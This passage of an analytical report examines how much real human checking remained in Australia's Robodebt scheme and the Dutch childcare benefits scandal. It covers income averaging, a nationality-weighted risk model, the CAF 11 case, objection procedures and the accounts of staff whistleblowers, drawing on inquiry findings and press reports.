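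Of the 40 per cent who replied, half accepted the tax figures. Holmes called the results alarming. She concluded that, at full scale, 60 per cent of cases could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). That matches the share who never replied. If we also count those who accepted the tax figures, tax data would have decided about 80 per cent of cases.

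Few people in the pilot appealed, but the appeals were often justified. Review officers had decided eight of the 45 appeals by the time of DHS's report. They varied the debt in five cases and set it aside in two, although most of the corrections were slight.

The manual phase began on 1 July 2015 and covered 100,000 discrepancies. DHS sent a letter with the compliance team's telephone number and gave the recipient 21 days to call. Staff no longer sent legal notices or asked employers for pay records. A recipient who called reached a compliance officer who could judge her explanation and enter the details she provided. If she did not call, or gave incomplete answers, the officer calculated the debt by averaging her income from the tax data.

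Officers therefore raised wrong debts by hand before the OCI existed. If the woman in the earlier example had missed the letter, an officer would no longer have had to find out when she had worked. The officer would have opened her file, averaged her wages and arrived at the same false debt of A$2,600 as the software.

The number of such debts is uncertain. If people responded at the same rate as in the pilot, officers would have averaged income in roughly 60,000 of the 100,000 cases. Not all of these cases would have led to a debt, and some of the debts would have been correct, since some people work steadily all year.

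Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee report, linked the end of manual income checks to the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) and dated it to November 2016. But Glenn's chronology puts the decision to stop asking employers 16 months earlier.

In this phase, compliance officers still made the formal decisions. They could see the file and change the result if the recipient called with better figures. One officer, who testified to the Royal Commission under the pseudonym Craig Simpson, did this work from May to December 2015. He could count on one hand the cases in which he had seen any sign of dishonesty, according to *Robodebt royal commission Centrelink worker bombshell*. Officers like him evidently learned something about the recipients, even though they could no longer get the records that would have cleared those recipients.

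The officers' formal role also mattered in court. In submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, lawyers challenging a debt argued that averaged data "did not enable the Compliance Officers to establish" that the person owed anything. If that is right, an officer who raised a debt on this basis herself made an unlawful decision, even if she followed her instructions exactly.

### The automated version, 2016–17

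In the OCI, no official handled the cases of people who did not reply. The system sent them a letter and then a reminder. When the deadline passed, it averaged their tax data, calculated the debt and issued the notice, without anyone signing an individual decision. Normal debt recovery followed. The Social Security (Administration) Act permits automated decisions, and Glenn's office saw the delegation under which DHS made them.

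People who did go online could reach an officer only in certain situations. The OCI accepted answers within preset tolerances and flagged any others as an "error" for a compliance officer to review. The officer either fixed the problem and returned the case to the system or assessed the evidence by hand. An officer was also supposed to call recipients who denied having worked for a listed employer. Glenn initially thought DHS had set the threshold for manual handling too high. A recipient who confirmed a correct annual total would not trigger it, because the system would detect no error.

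A recipient could also ask for a reassessment after receiving a debt. In six of the complaints that Glenn investigated, staff had reassessed the debt with the following results:

| Complainant | Debt raised by the OCI | Debt after reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | nil |
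| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | nil |

Together, the six debts fell by 92 per cent. Michael Tull of the CPSU, the staff union, said in The Guardian (2017) that in almost every case members reviewed, they found that the person owed nothing or only a fraction of the debt. In one case, a debt of A$9,000 fell to A$90. Both sets of cases come from people who disputed their debts, so they cannot be used to estimate how wrong the average debt was. But they show that staff could override an averaged figure once somebody asked them to and supplied the evidence.

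Recipients struggled to get that far because most of the staff they reached had no such power. DHS told service-centre staff to answer general questions, help people register online and refer anyone in difficulty to the compliance helpline. Many recipients' records carried a note telling staff to send them back to their online account. One recipient, Mr J, said that he spent 47 minutes on the telephone in December 2016, part of it on hold, before a staff member found an apparent error in the calculation and told him he need do nothing more. Two days later he nevertheless received a letter demanding A$92.28. DHS dropped the debt only after he gave it his earnings over the telephone.

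Compliance officers had more authority, but DHS allegedly forbade them to use much of it. Henman reported that they were ordered not to intervene and not to use evidence already on file, and a whistleblower's letter of January 2017 describes the same orders. According to *Centrelink staff told not to fix mistakes in debt notices*, a Guardian story reposted by linksunten, the letter added that officers could correct an error only if the recipient had spotted it, even when they could prove that the debt was wrong.

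Another account, archived by News Sniffer, concerns people who had received sickness allowance. A source said that Centrelink might hold documents about a person's medical condition, but that compliance officers were "not allowed to look in the system" for them.

These reports are less independent than they seem. *Whistleblower*, by the campaign group GetUp, lists the same five faults as a summary that Holmes quoted, so both probably come from the same letter. DHS dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect but introduced a manual check, which Holmes considered a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid. All these accounts describe the OCI and do not establish whether DHS had given officers the same order during the manual phase.

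Ms H's case fits the whistleblower's description. The tax data recorded her as working for one business throughout 2010–11, although she had left in November 2010. Centrelink had confirmed the date with the business that December and put it on her record. When she disputed the debt in 2016, a compliance officer decided that she had worked there all year, and a debt collector then demanded the full sum. By her account, another officer told her there was nothing she could do without payslips and a separation certificate. DHS attributed the wrong decision to error, but an officer following orders not to consult earlier evidence would have made the same decision.

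The Senate committee's 2022 report gave another example, about a disability pensioner with a brain injury. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), the report concluded that employees were "unable to override automated processes". The reasons differed from case to case. If a recipient did not reply, no employee looked at her case. If she went to a service centre, the staff had no authority to alter a debt. A compliance officer could alter it, but apparently had orders to wait until the recipient found the mistake.

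### Letters and debts

Comparisons of scale usually set 20,000 reviews a year under the old procedure against 20,000 notices a week under the OCI, or 52 times as many. The weekly figure counts the letters that opened a case, not debts. Holmes calls them "notifications" in the overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

The planned increase over a whole year was somewhat smaller. DHS told Glenn it expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number.

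Debts rose less steeply than letters. DHS sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016. If it sent nearly all of them after the September launch, it averaged about 7,300 a week until the end of the year. Under the old procedure, 20,000 reviews a year would have led to about 16,000 debts, or 310 a week, assuming that one discrepancy in five led to no debt. On this estimate, the OCI raised debts about 24 times as fast as the officers had.

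If the 99,404 recipients with averaged debts in late January 2017 were 76 per cent of those who had gone through the OCI, about 131,000 people had gone through it. That is close to the number who had received debt notices and far below the number of letters DHS would have sent by then, so the 76 per cent probably refers to people whose cases had finished.

The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022) reports that Karen Harfield, then DHS's general manager for customer compliance, testified that she knew by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more recipients than intended.

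### Staff return in 2017

DHS brought officers back into more cases from February 2017. Under the renamed scheme, Employment Income Confirmation, a case went to an officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had received allowances or lump sums, or had neither payslips nor bank statements. DHS put the helpline number on its letters, sent the initial letters by registered mail and gave people 28 days to reply. If recipients had not completed the review after two reminders, staff tried to phone them.

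DHS's instructions for this version, released in Right to Know's *LEX45328*, set out what each group of staff could do. Service-centre employees could explain the process and encourage people to finish it online, but they were not to process a review themselves or cancel one "under any circumstances". Compliance officers could complete a review with the recipient by telephone. They had to make sure the record matched the recipient's answers and explain a debt in full if asked.

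This gave people who took part a real human check, but it did little for those who did not reply, because DHS still applied the tax data to their records after the deadline. Even when a case qualified for an officer's attention, the recipient often got only an automated instruction to call within 14 days and a warning that DHS might otherwise use the tax data. Someone who had entered her fortnightly pay could also lose the benefit of it, because the system was to apply the tax data automatically if she did not accept or review the provisional result within 14 days.

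DHS stopped adding the penalty automatically for people who replied. Glenn gave inconsistent accounts of what happened to those who did not. He wrote in one passage that DHS would no longer add the penalty automatically for people who had not made contact, and in another that it would still do so if they had offered no excuse.

Under the last version of Robodebt, Check and Update Past Income, DHS still averaged income when a difference remained unexplained, according to Services Australia's guidance page "Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme".

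### What the Ombudsman saw and missed

Glenn's April 2017 investigation still gives the best description of how the OCI worked. He recognised that the system had moved difficult fact-finding from DHS to recipients, and that this was unfair to those who had to find evidence several years old. He recommended that DHS use its powers to get records from employers and banks when people could not, and check its own files when someone had stopped working for an employer. Both steps would have restored parts of the old review.

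His conclusion about accuracy was much weaker. He was satisfied that the OCI's debts were accurate given the information DHS had when it made the decision. By that standard, the A$2,600 debt in the earlier example is accurate, because the arithmetic is correct and DHS did not know when the woman had worked. But under the Act, the debt depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

Glenn was also reassured that about 20 per cent of discrepancies produced no debt after contact with the recipient, much as under the old procedure. The two figures are not comparable. Officers had previously sought actual pay records before raising a debt, so most of the other 80 per cent had been investigated and still found to be debts. Under the OCI, the 80 per cent included everyone who had never replied. DHS had also moved on to less suspicious files, so a reliable process should have cleared a higher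 proportion of people than before. Glenn noted that the later cases might contain a larger share that were not debts, but he did not conclude that the 20 per cent figure should have risen.

The investigation covered only debts raised by the OCI. Glenn described how officers had averaged incomes by hand in 2015–16, but did not examine whether the resulting debts were correct. He attributed the failures in Ms H's case to human error and gaps in training. This explanation leaves out the possibility that officers were obeying an order.

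After senior officials had misled his office, he also missed that the scheme was unlawful, although he quoted DHS's own guidelines, which treated averaging as a last resort and required evidence of a legally recoverable debt.

### Records that would show how often officers intervened

Centrelink's case records could show how often officers replaced an averaged figure with real earnings, which complaints and press reports cannot. The exhibit list of the Robodebt Royal Commission includes a register of cases from the 2015 pilot and an "Averaging Example Sheet", which may show what officers did with individual files and how DHS taught them to average. For the OCI, the most useful records would be the cases the system sent to officers as errors and the history of every reassessment.

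An audit would have to separate the debts that officers changed because a recipient sent new information from those they changed because of evidence already on file. If officers almost never used the evidence on file, even when it plainly contradicted the tax data, the whistleblower was probably right about the order. If they often used it, the order either did not exist or had little effect. The same count for the manual phase would show whether officers had more freedom before automation.

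The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted the debts that were due for refund or cancellation because they were based wholly or partly on averaging, so DHS's successor can evidently identify them. According to a document on Right to Know, staff later carried out a sampling exercise similar to an audit but on a smaller scale. They recalculated past debts in MultiCal, leaving out some that the tool could not handle.

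An audit of this kind would also need to include people who never contacted DHS, since nobody had checked their debts against real earnings. DHS told Glenn in February 2017 that it had not modelled how many of its debts were too high or too low. He suggested that DHS test a sizeable sample, including people who had not answered the first letter.

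## What human checking remained in the Dutch benefits department

Dutch officials were involved throughout the process, reading parents' contracts and bank statements, ordering payments to stop and turning down requests for repayment plans. What an official could do for a parent depended on how her file had arrived. A computer model might have flagged her application as risky, or the CAF team might have suspected her childcare agency of fraud. If she already owed money, an official also had to judge how far she was to blame before she could get an affordable repayment plan.

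### Applications the risk model selected

Officials never saw most applications. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reconstructs the process. The department's computer system calculated the benefit from the details the parent had entered and drew up a draft award. It held back a limited number of doubtful drafts for an official to check. Once a month, it turned the rest into formal decisions and prepared the payments.

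From 2013, the department used a risk-classification model to help choose these drafts. The model was trained on past applications, which produced a scorecard with points for several dozen characteristics, such as the distance between the parent's home and the childcare. It added up each application's points and expressed the risk of an error as a number between 0 and 1. One suspicious characteristic was not enough for a high score. According to the department's director, the model was meant to prevent mistakes while the department was still paying advances, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year.

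The regulator received two accounts of which applications officials checked. An employee said that officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores, apparently every month. The department wrote that officials checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. If the employee was right, officials received about 1,200 applications a year from the model, while about 583,000 households received childcare benefit.

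Officials did not learn why the model had selected an application. The tax administration confirmed in writing to the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that officials could not see which characteristics had produced the score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies largely on the regulator's findings, describes the model as a "black box" for the officials who used it.

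If an official knew, for example, that an application scored high mainly because the parent lived 60 kilometres from her childminder, he could telephone her, learn that she worked near the childminder, and release the payment. If he knew only that the application was risky, he had to look for errors everywhere, and he had a good chance of finding one in a file full of contracts, timesheets and bank statements. He also could not discount a score that rested on a bad reason. Until October 2018, the model gave applicants a higher score if they were not Dutch citizens. The official could see an applicant's nationality on his screen, because it affects a foreigner's entitlement to benefits, but he could not see that the model had already counted it against her.

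The official still had a real decision to make about the application itself. He could check the details without contacting the parent, telephone her, ask for documents by letter or invite her to an office. The parent might have to wait for her money while he did this. He then approved the application in full or in part, and the department paid any arrears with the first payment. According to Amnesty International, he could also label the application fraudulent.

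Amnesty International wrote in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a summary of its research, that the model adapted itself with "no meaningful human oversight". This criticism of the model's supervision goes slightly too far, since the department updated the model regularly and the citizenship indicator disappeared when training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. But that reason was statistical, and by Amnesty's account the tax authorities had not assessed the risk of discrimination before they started using the model. Computable reported that the regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the department's handling of nationality data.

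The department's statements about the model call for some caution. In July 2017 the tax administration told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and in April 2019 the department's director admitted that this had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator could check the later statements about citizenship against eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019, but it cited only the department's letters as evidence of what officials saw on their screens. Still, the department had little reason to say falsely that its staff worked without key information.

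### Parents in a CAF case

A CAF case started with a suspicion about a childcare business. Tips came from municipal health services, the police or other parts of the tax administration, and might concern inconsistent timesheets, incomplete contracts or a childminder with too many children. The CAF team investigated, sometimes by visiting childminders, and sent its recommendations to the office that had passed on the tip. The team could not stop a benefit. Formally, the benefits department had to make its own decision, which should have been the first check on the team's suspicions.

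According to the 2020 inquiry by the House of Representatives of the States General, the department often responded with a "soft stop". It ended payments to all the agency's customers from a future date, and parents had until then to prove they were entitled to them by sending in a large number of documents. The department's managers had decided in 2013 that staff should check these documents intensively, with "zero tolerance", and should not send reminders. The department used the soft stop extensively until mid-2016.

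The lack of reminders mattered because a parent could lose several years' benefit over a single missing document. The National Ombudsman later pointed out that the law required the department to give parents a second chance to supply their papers. The department at first changed its practice only in CAF cases, fraud investigations and other intensive checks, then more broadly in 2020.

Such a check was likely to find something wrong. The 2024 inquiry's written answers, published as Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), listed small errors that had led to full repayment, including a wrong date of birth, a mistake in the hourly rate or total hours, a missing signature, and a missing name or address for the child. When the social affairs ministry began its own project against poor childminding agencies in early 2014, it already knew that timesheets were missing in about 80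 per cent of cases. An official who demanded timesheets from such an agency's customers would have caught honest parents as well as dishonest ones.

#### CAF 11

The best-documented case is CAF 11, which the team called "Hawaï". It concerned the childminding agency Dadim. The Dutch House of Representatives reconstructed the sequence of events from official documents.

In 2011 a municipal health service sent in two tips about Dadim. The CAF team took them up in 2013 and made sixteen visits to childminders late that year. On 10 April 2014, the managers responsible for enforcement in the benefits department decided to stop the payments of around 302 parents. One of these managers, who also worked for the CAF team, issued the order. The form gave insufficient reasons for the order, or none.

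The CAF team did not visit Dadim itself to check its administration until late May, and the consultations that found no evidence of fraud at the agency came later. By then the order was more than a month old, and the department did not withdraw it.

The separation between the CAF team and the benefits department therefore gave parents very little protection. The person who issued the order belonged to both, and the managers decided before they had looked at the agency's books or at any individual family. Case workers could not have learned from the form what a particular parent had done wrong. The 2024 committee uses "CAF" for everyone who took part in this kind of fraud control, wherever in the tax administration they worked. CAF 11 shows why, because the team raised the suspicion, managers stopped the payments and case workers collected the documents.

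Two months before the order, senior officials had discussed how many innocent people such actions would affect. Hans Blokpoel, the managing director of the tax administration, said in February 2014 that 80 per cent of the people in a CAF case were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". He later testified that this was an assumption, which he had meant as a warning. Peter Veld, the head of the tax administration, accepted the approach anyway. Even if the assumption had been correct, the CAF 11 order would have stopped payments to about 60 innocent parents.

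The outcome of CAF 11 does not support the 80 per cent figure. The finance minister reported that 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation by 24 December 2019. They received it after an advisory committee found institutional bias against the whole group, so we cannot infer from the payments how many had made mistakes in their paperwork.

In February 2014, the same group of senior officials also lowered the standard for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the benefits department, testified that employees were under great pressure to tackle fraud and that he had believed fraud was very widespread. He did ask for more attention to the tone of the CAF team's weekly reports, which contained the phrase "Licence to disturb", and later called it unprofessional and disrespectful.

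#### Groups that officials chose themselves

Staff could also put together a suspect group by hand, without a self-learning model. Amnesty International reports that after a tip about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the tax authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". In these cases, human involvement widened the suspicion instead of correcting it.

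Information also passed between the two systems. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, CAF investigators sometimes asked for the risk model's scores for parents they were investigating. In February 2014, senior officials decided to add CAF files to the sources for risk selection. A parent who used a suspect agency might therefore be checked a second time because of the first check.

### The malice or gross negligence label

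Officials had more room for judgement in deciding whether a parent's debt probably resulted from malice or gross negligence than at any other step in the process, because the decision depended on what the parent had known and how careless they had been. In some cases the answer was fairly obvious. In November 2014, for example, officials told the state secretary of suspected cases in which there had been no childcare at all.

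But officials applied the label far more often than such cases can explain. They used it to refuse about two-thirds of requests for personal plans, often without a second assessor. In November 2014 the state secretary told parliament that personal plans were unavailable in proven cases of malice or gross negligence, but officials could refuse a plan if they only thought either was likely.

The random check found 94 per cent of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020, according to the House of Representatives of the States General. In these cases officials had not properly recorded the reason for the label, had no clear evidence of serious fault, or had not told the parent their grounds. Nearly every time, then, an official had either failed to show why the parent deserved the label or left her unable to contest it. If the sample was representative, this happened to between 23,500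 and 32,900 of the 25,000 to 35,000 people labelled from 2012 to 2019. Some of them may still have deserved the label, since a poorly recorded decision may have been right.

One possible reason is that officials did not examine the requests individually. A memo from February 2016 proposed a quick way to clear 7,000 outstanding requests for personal plans. Parents who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit would receive the label by default, without verification. The memo reached parliament only in November 2020, the day after the committee's last public hearing. When the committee reported that December, it did not know the memo's status or what had resulted from it.

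Amnesty International presents the €3,000 rule as established practice, but the committee's report, which it cites, describes only a proposal. A memorandum of 5 November 2019 provides some other evidence for the rule. It explained that the label fell mostly on people with childcare benefit debts because the sums were high and because the administration used a financial threshold. The committee's account does not say whether that threshold was €3,000, or whether officials still looked at the evidence once a debt had crossed it.

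A default based on the size of the debt would have been especially unfair under the all-or-nothing approach. The parent in the earlier example had left €500 unpaid, which was well below the threshold. But because the department reclaimed €9,000, she would automatically have counted as seriously at fault, even though the larger sum resulted from the department's own method of recovery and was no further evidence about her honesty.

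People labelled as having acted with malice or gross negligence still owed €192 million for the years 2005 to 2012, according to an internal memo that never reached the state secretary. He suspended new investigations into malice or gross negligence in late 2019, after parliament had asked for details. He also promised to suspend forced repayment for people who had been denied a personal repayment plan because of the label.

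### Why objections did not correct the errors

A parent could object to a decision, and the department then had to reconsider it before she went to court. This should have been the best safeguard, because the official handling the objection had the file, the parent's account and the power to reverse the decision.

Many parents could not challenge the decisions effectively because they did not know what they had to disprove. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities consistently refused to clarify their decisions, and parents who asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing often got no reply. In CAF 11, the order to stop the payments did not contain proper reasons.

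The reconsideration was not independent of the first assessor, so an official who had concluded that a parent could not prove her case might influence the review of that conclusion. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the department's legal adviser, who was supposed to ensure that it applied the law correctly, could not advise independently of the rest of the organisation either.

The department was also slow to handle objections. By 2015 the state secretary knew that this concerned the Ombudsman, but the delays continued. In December 2018, on her second day as director, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on monitoring, to meet the commitments in the department's anti-fraud business case. While waiting for a decision, a parent whose benefit had stopped had to keep paying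 her childminder or give up the childcare.

The all-or-nothing approach, rather than any of these faults, was the decisive reason parents also lost when an official or a judge did examine the case. A parent could clear herself of fraud and still owe the whole year's benefit. The 2024 inquiry by the House of Representatives concluded that the administrative courts had known of such distressing cases and ignored them.

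Objecting to a debt was more useful in Australia, at least for people who managed to do it, because they could use payslips to replace the wrong figures behind the debt. Dutch parents often faced a debt that the department had calculated correctly under an extremely harsh rule, and better evidence could not reduce that debt unless it removed the error altogether.

### Which decisions were real

Officials had a real choice at some of these points and almost none at others:

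| Decision | Real or nominal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an application that the risk model had selected | Real | The official could question the parent and release the payment, but did not know why the model had selected her |
| Stopping payments in CAF 11 | Real for the managers, nominal for case workers | Managers decided for about 302 parents at once |
| Judging a parent's documents | Real, within strict instructions | The official decided whether her proof was sufficient, but was not to send reminders |
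| Setting the sum to reclaim after finding an error | Nominal | The all-or-nothing approach fixed the sum |
| Applying the malice or gross negligence label | Real in law, uncertain in practice | A financial threshold may have replaced individual judgement |
| Deciding an objection | Partly nominal | The official could correct a finding of fact, but usually not the severity of the rule |

The entry on documents is the least certain. An official told to show zero tolerance could still decide whether a blurred signature counted, and a sympathetic one could probably have accepted a lot of imperfect paperwork. The weekly CAF reports suggest that at least some officials were not inclined to do so. But those reports came from the CAF team, so they are weaker evidence about the case workers in the benefits department who read parents' papers.

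The harsh results also do not show that the officials wanted them. When asked whether those involved had deliberately used nationality to single people out, the 2024 committee told the Tweede Kamer in writing that it had not investigated their intentions.

Dutch officials had more power than their Robodebt counterparts at the points where the harm occurred. In CAF 11, a person ordered the stop to the whole group's benefits, and officials then went through the parents' documents. Robodebt's Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) could raise a debt that no official had looked at. The Dutch process gave officials more chances to stop a mistake, but most of them depended on an official being willing to believe the parent.

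### What case files could still show

Fairly simple statistics could resolve the doubt about the February 2016 memo. If officials judged each parent's conduct, parents who owed €2,900 should have received the label about as often as those who owed €3,100. If officials applied the proposed default, refusals should jump at €3,000, but only after the memo. The same comparison at other amounts would show whether officials used a different threshold.

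The most useful figure for the risk model would be how often officials approved the applications it selected. If they approved many, the check was working, at least for parents who could supply their documents. If they approved hardly any, either the model was very accurate or officials took selection as proof that an application was incorrect. To find out which, a second official could reassess a sample of the files without knowing the score. The reassessment would need to distinguish fraud and substantial errors from missing signatures, since the department treated all of them as incorrect.

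In the CAF cases, the order forms and payment records should show when officials first looked at each family's circumstances, and how many parents got their benefit back before they objected. Objection files could show how often the first assessor took part in the review, and whether parents did better when that assessor was not involved.

The department did not document how it trained the risk model before March 2016, so Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not independently verify the tax administration's statement that the model used citizenship in its first years. An employee deleted the results of database searches that listed applicants by nationality, citing European privacy rules. One result survived in an employee's own files. The department had planned to run the search every month from July 2013, but the regulator could no longer establish how often it did so or what the employee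 did with the results.

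## What Centrelink staff reported and how managers responded

As early as January 2016, six months before DHS released the automated version, some Centrelink employees told their managers that Robodebt was producing wrong debts. The staff union, the CPSU, later said staff had known the scheme was unethical and illegal. The recorded objections from 2016 and 2017 are mostly about accuracy and fairness, and hardly any are about the law. They also come from too few people to show what most employees thought.

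### Colleen Taylor

The best-documented objection came from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland who worked on the manual phase of Robodebt, when officers averaged incomes by hand. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), she became concerned that the process could not identify all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. Macdonald reports that she was concerned averaged income data would raise unjustified debts.

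Taylor objected to the method rather than to careless work by colleagues. DHS had stopped asking employers for pay records in July 2015, so an officer who followed the new instructions perfectly would still have raised debts that people did not owe. Better training could not have solved this. DHS would have had to start asking employers again or drop the cases where it had no proof.

In early 2016 Taylor raised the problem with her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk, then with her assistant director and director. *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2022) lists "In-Confidence emails from Jan 2016 re concerns" among the exhibits from the day she testified, so she had written evidence that she had spoken up. DHS released the OCI in July 2016 with averaging built in.

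Head office already had figures that supported Taylor. In 2014 DHS had compared debts based on averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, although that percentage does not show by how much. In November 2015, two months before Taylor's emails, general manager Mark Withnell advised that a draft brief on the 2015 pilot would not go to the secretary of DHS, Kathryn Campbell. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, Commissioner Holmes considered two explanations possible: Campbell preferred to hear the results orally, or officials were afraid to give her bad news.

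On 25 January 2017, amid widespread press reports of false debts, Campbell emailed her staff about misrepresentations in the media and assured them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. The cabinet proposal of March 2015 had contained almost the same assurance, which Holmes found had obscured the use of averaging. The Royal Commission called Campbell's assurance false and said it did not address the concerns people had raised. Anyone who had reviewed files before July 2015 could have told that the process had changed, but a new recruit would have found it harder to tell.

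Taylor replied under the subject line "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary 25 Jan 2017". She wrote that, as a compliance unit, "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". Her email is quoted in *Don't feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme* by Bill Shorten, a Labor minister and political opponent of the government that introduced Robodebt. The exhibits also include a document called "Response to the Secretary", about six pages long judging by the page numbering. In one forwarded set, the numbering continues into her emails of January 2016, so whoever received that set probably also had proof that she had raised her concerns a year earlier.

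The Attorney-General's Department dates Taylor's reply to 25 January, the day of Campbell's message, whereas Macdonald places it in February. The subject line gives the date of Campbell's message but not of the reply. Taylor would have had little need to include that date if she was answering the same day, which slightly favours February, but the exhibit titles are not conclusive.

Karen Harfield, DHS's general manager for customer compliance, came to see Taylor. Harfield testified that she already knew by then that averaging was affecting more people than intended, so some of Taylor's concerns can hardly have surprised her. Holmes found that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns of either Taylor or the anonymous whistleblower whose letter had appeared in the press that January. The New Daily (2024) reported that the public service commissioner's office later found breaches in Campbell's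 conduct, including an inadequate response to whistleblower complaints.

From February until August 2017, DHS stopped applying averaged tax data to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The suspension followed weeks of public criticism, and there is no sign that Taylor's email caused it. Taylor retired that July. According to The Canberra Times, she had come to see the public service as callously indifferent to the people it served.

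Holmes wrote in her report, in a passage quoted by the Goulburn Post, that Taylor had been "absolutely correct in the points she made" and that it was a shame that "people of her calibre were not listened to". Taylor had reached almost every level of management above her, and one senior manager had visited her in person. But DHS never took up her central point, that it should not turn missing evidence into a debt.

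### Jeannie-Marie Blake

Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, says that she objected in 2016 and that managers mistreated her for it. Her account is part of a Federal Court claim against the Commonwealth, so most of what follows is alleged rather than proven.

Blake says she thought it "wrong to average incomes" when staff knew that casual workers' earnings varied from fortnight to fortnight. By her account, her team leader responded around mid-2016 with three options, none of which involved anyone checking whether she was right. She could continue with the work, ask for a transfer to another team or department, or find a job outside the public service.

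She testified to the Royal Commission in January 2023 and said that she and her colleagues had been told to get the job done with "no care on accuracy, no care on correctness". Much of her claim concerns alleged reprisal, meaning punishment for having spoken up. Neilson reports the following allegations:

- When Blake told a director that she intended to testify, he warned her to be careful, because it "could cost you your job if you're not telling the truth".
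- After she had testified, managers checked more of her work than was usual. When she asked why, a team leader replied, "I don't know, I've just been told to."
- An online retailer sold a mug with her face and a line from her testimony on it. The team leader told her not to bring it to the office because it might offend others.
- She stopped working in May 2023 and applied for incapacity payments, but was still instructed to take a superior's call about the Commission's final report. In that call she was told that a breach of the code of conduct could lead to a warning, suspension or dismissal.

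Some of these incidents could have innocent explanations. A director might tell any witness to be accurate, and a manager might explain the code of conduct to every employee the report could affect. The extra checks on Blake's work are easier to test, because Services Australia's records should show how much of it managers checked before and after January 2023, and whether they also checked her colleagues' work more often in those months.

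The Commonwealth has denied that it received Blake's concerns about the lawfulness of Robodebt or of any other Services Australia process. This denial covers only concerns about lawfulness. In *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026), Blake describes speaking up about the scheme's "validity, unfairness and ethics". If she told her team leader that averaging was wrong for casual workers but did not mention the law, both sides could be telling the truth. "Validity" could refer to the arithmetic behind a debt or to its legal basis, and the court may have to decide what she said.

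By late July 2026 Blake had filed a further amended statement of claim, and the reports of the case mention no judgment. She is seeking damages for hurt, stress and humiliation, plus the difference between her normal pay and her incapacity payments. In a newspaper column reposted by QOSHE as *I am a robodebt whistleblower* (2025), she called for a Whistleblower Protection Authority and wrote that she had experienced the lack of support for whistleblowers first-hand.

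### What other employees told the Royal Commission

Taren Preston, a DHS social worker, testified on the last day of hearings. She was on maternity leave when Robodebt was introduced. The Canberra Times reports that when she returned, she noticed that attitudes towards people with debts had changed, and the paper describes the new culture as "so sad, too bad". Her absence made the change easier to see than it was for colleagues who had stayed, who would have seen it happen gradually.

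Preston's testimony complicates the union's account of a workforce that opposed the scheme. If the culture at Centrelink became dismissive, some employees must have accepted or even shared that attitude. One social worker's impression cannot show how many did, or whether they had stopped arguing with the system or believed that recipients were dishonest. Holmes's chapter on DHS employees found that Robodebt brought a cultural shift that put pressure on staff, but this does not establish either point.

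From 2014 to 2017, Luke Baker was an authorised review officer, reconsidering decisions that recipients disputed. He testified that there was "no rationale" for how debts came up in the system, and that the premise behind them seemed "bizarre or magical". Bannister reports in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that the debt team had previously supplied an explanation with each debt, but that these explanations were now missing. An officer who does not know how a debt was calculated cannot easily tell the recipient why it is right, or find where it went wrong. If the recipient had no payslips either, an appeal could become a human check in name only.

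The Royal Commission also received anonymous submissions from employees and published some shortly before its final report. According to Riotact, the employees feared repercussions if they gave their names. They wrote that frontline staff knew they were taking part in illegal debt recovery, and that their bosses knew too. These are the most direct statements that staff knew the scheme was illegal. But the employees wrote them years after the government had conceded the point in court, and readers cannot tell what they said or believed in 2016.

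Holmes's chapter on DHS employees is mainly about how the work affected them. It records that Robodebt increased workloads, made recipients more distressed and damaged some employees' morale. Some staff felt they lacked the training to help people with mental health problems or to deal with suicidal callers. One reported hearing several suicide attempts over the telephone and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Others felt they risked making incorrect decisions or giving people wrong advice about their rights.

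Uncertainty of this kind probably discouraged dissent. An employee who doubts her training may assume she has misunderstood the calculation, and may lack the confidence to tell a manager that the department is wrong. Staff turnover may have made this worse. DHS relied increasingly on short-term contracts, and in 2018 began to use workers from labour hire companies, because far more recipients needed to speak to a person than it had planned for. Someone hired that year might never have seen a review in which an officer obtained payroll records from the employer, and so would have had less reason to find averaging strange.

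Holmes added that she did not assume the evidence from staff reflected every employee's experience.

### The union's warnings

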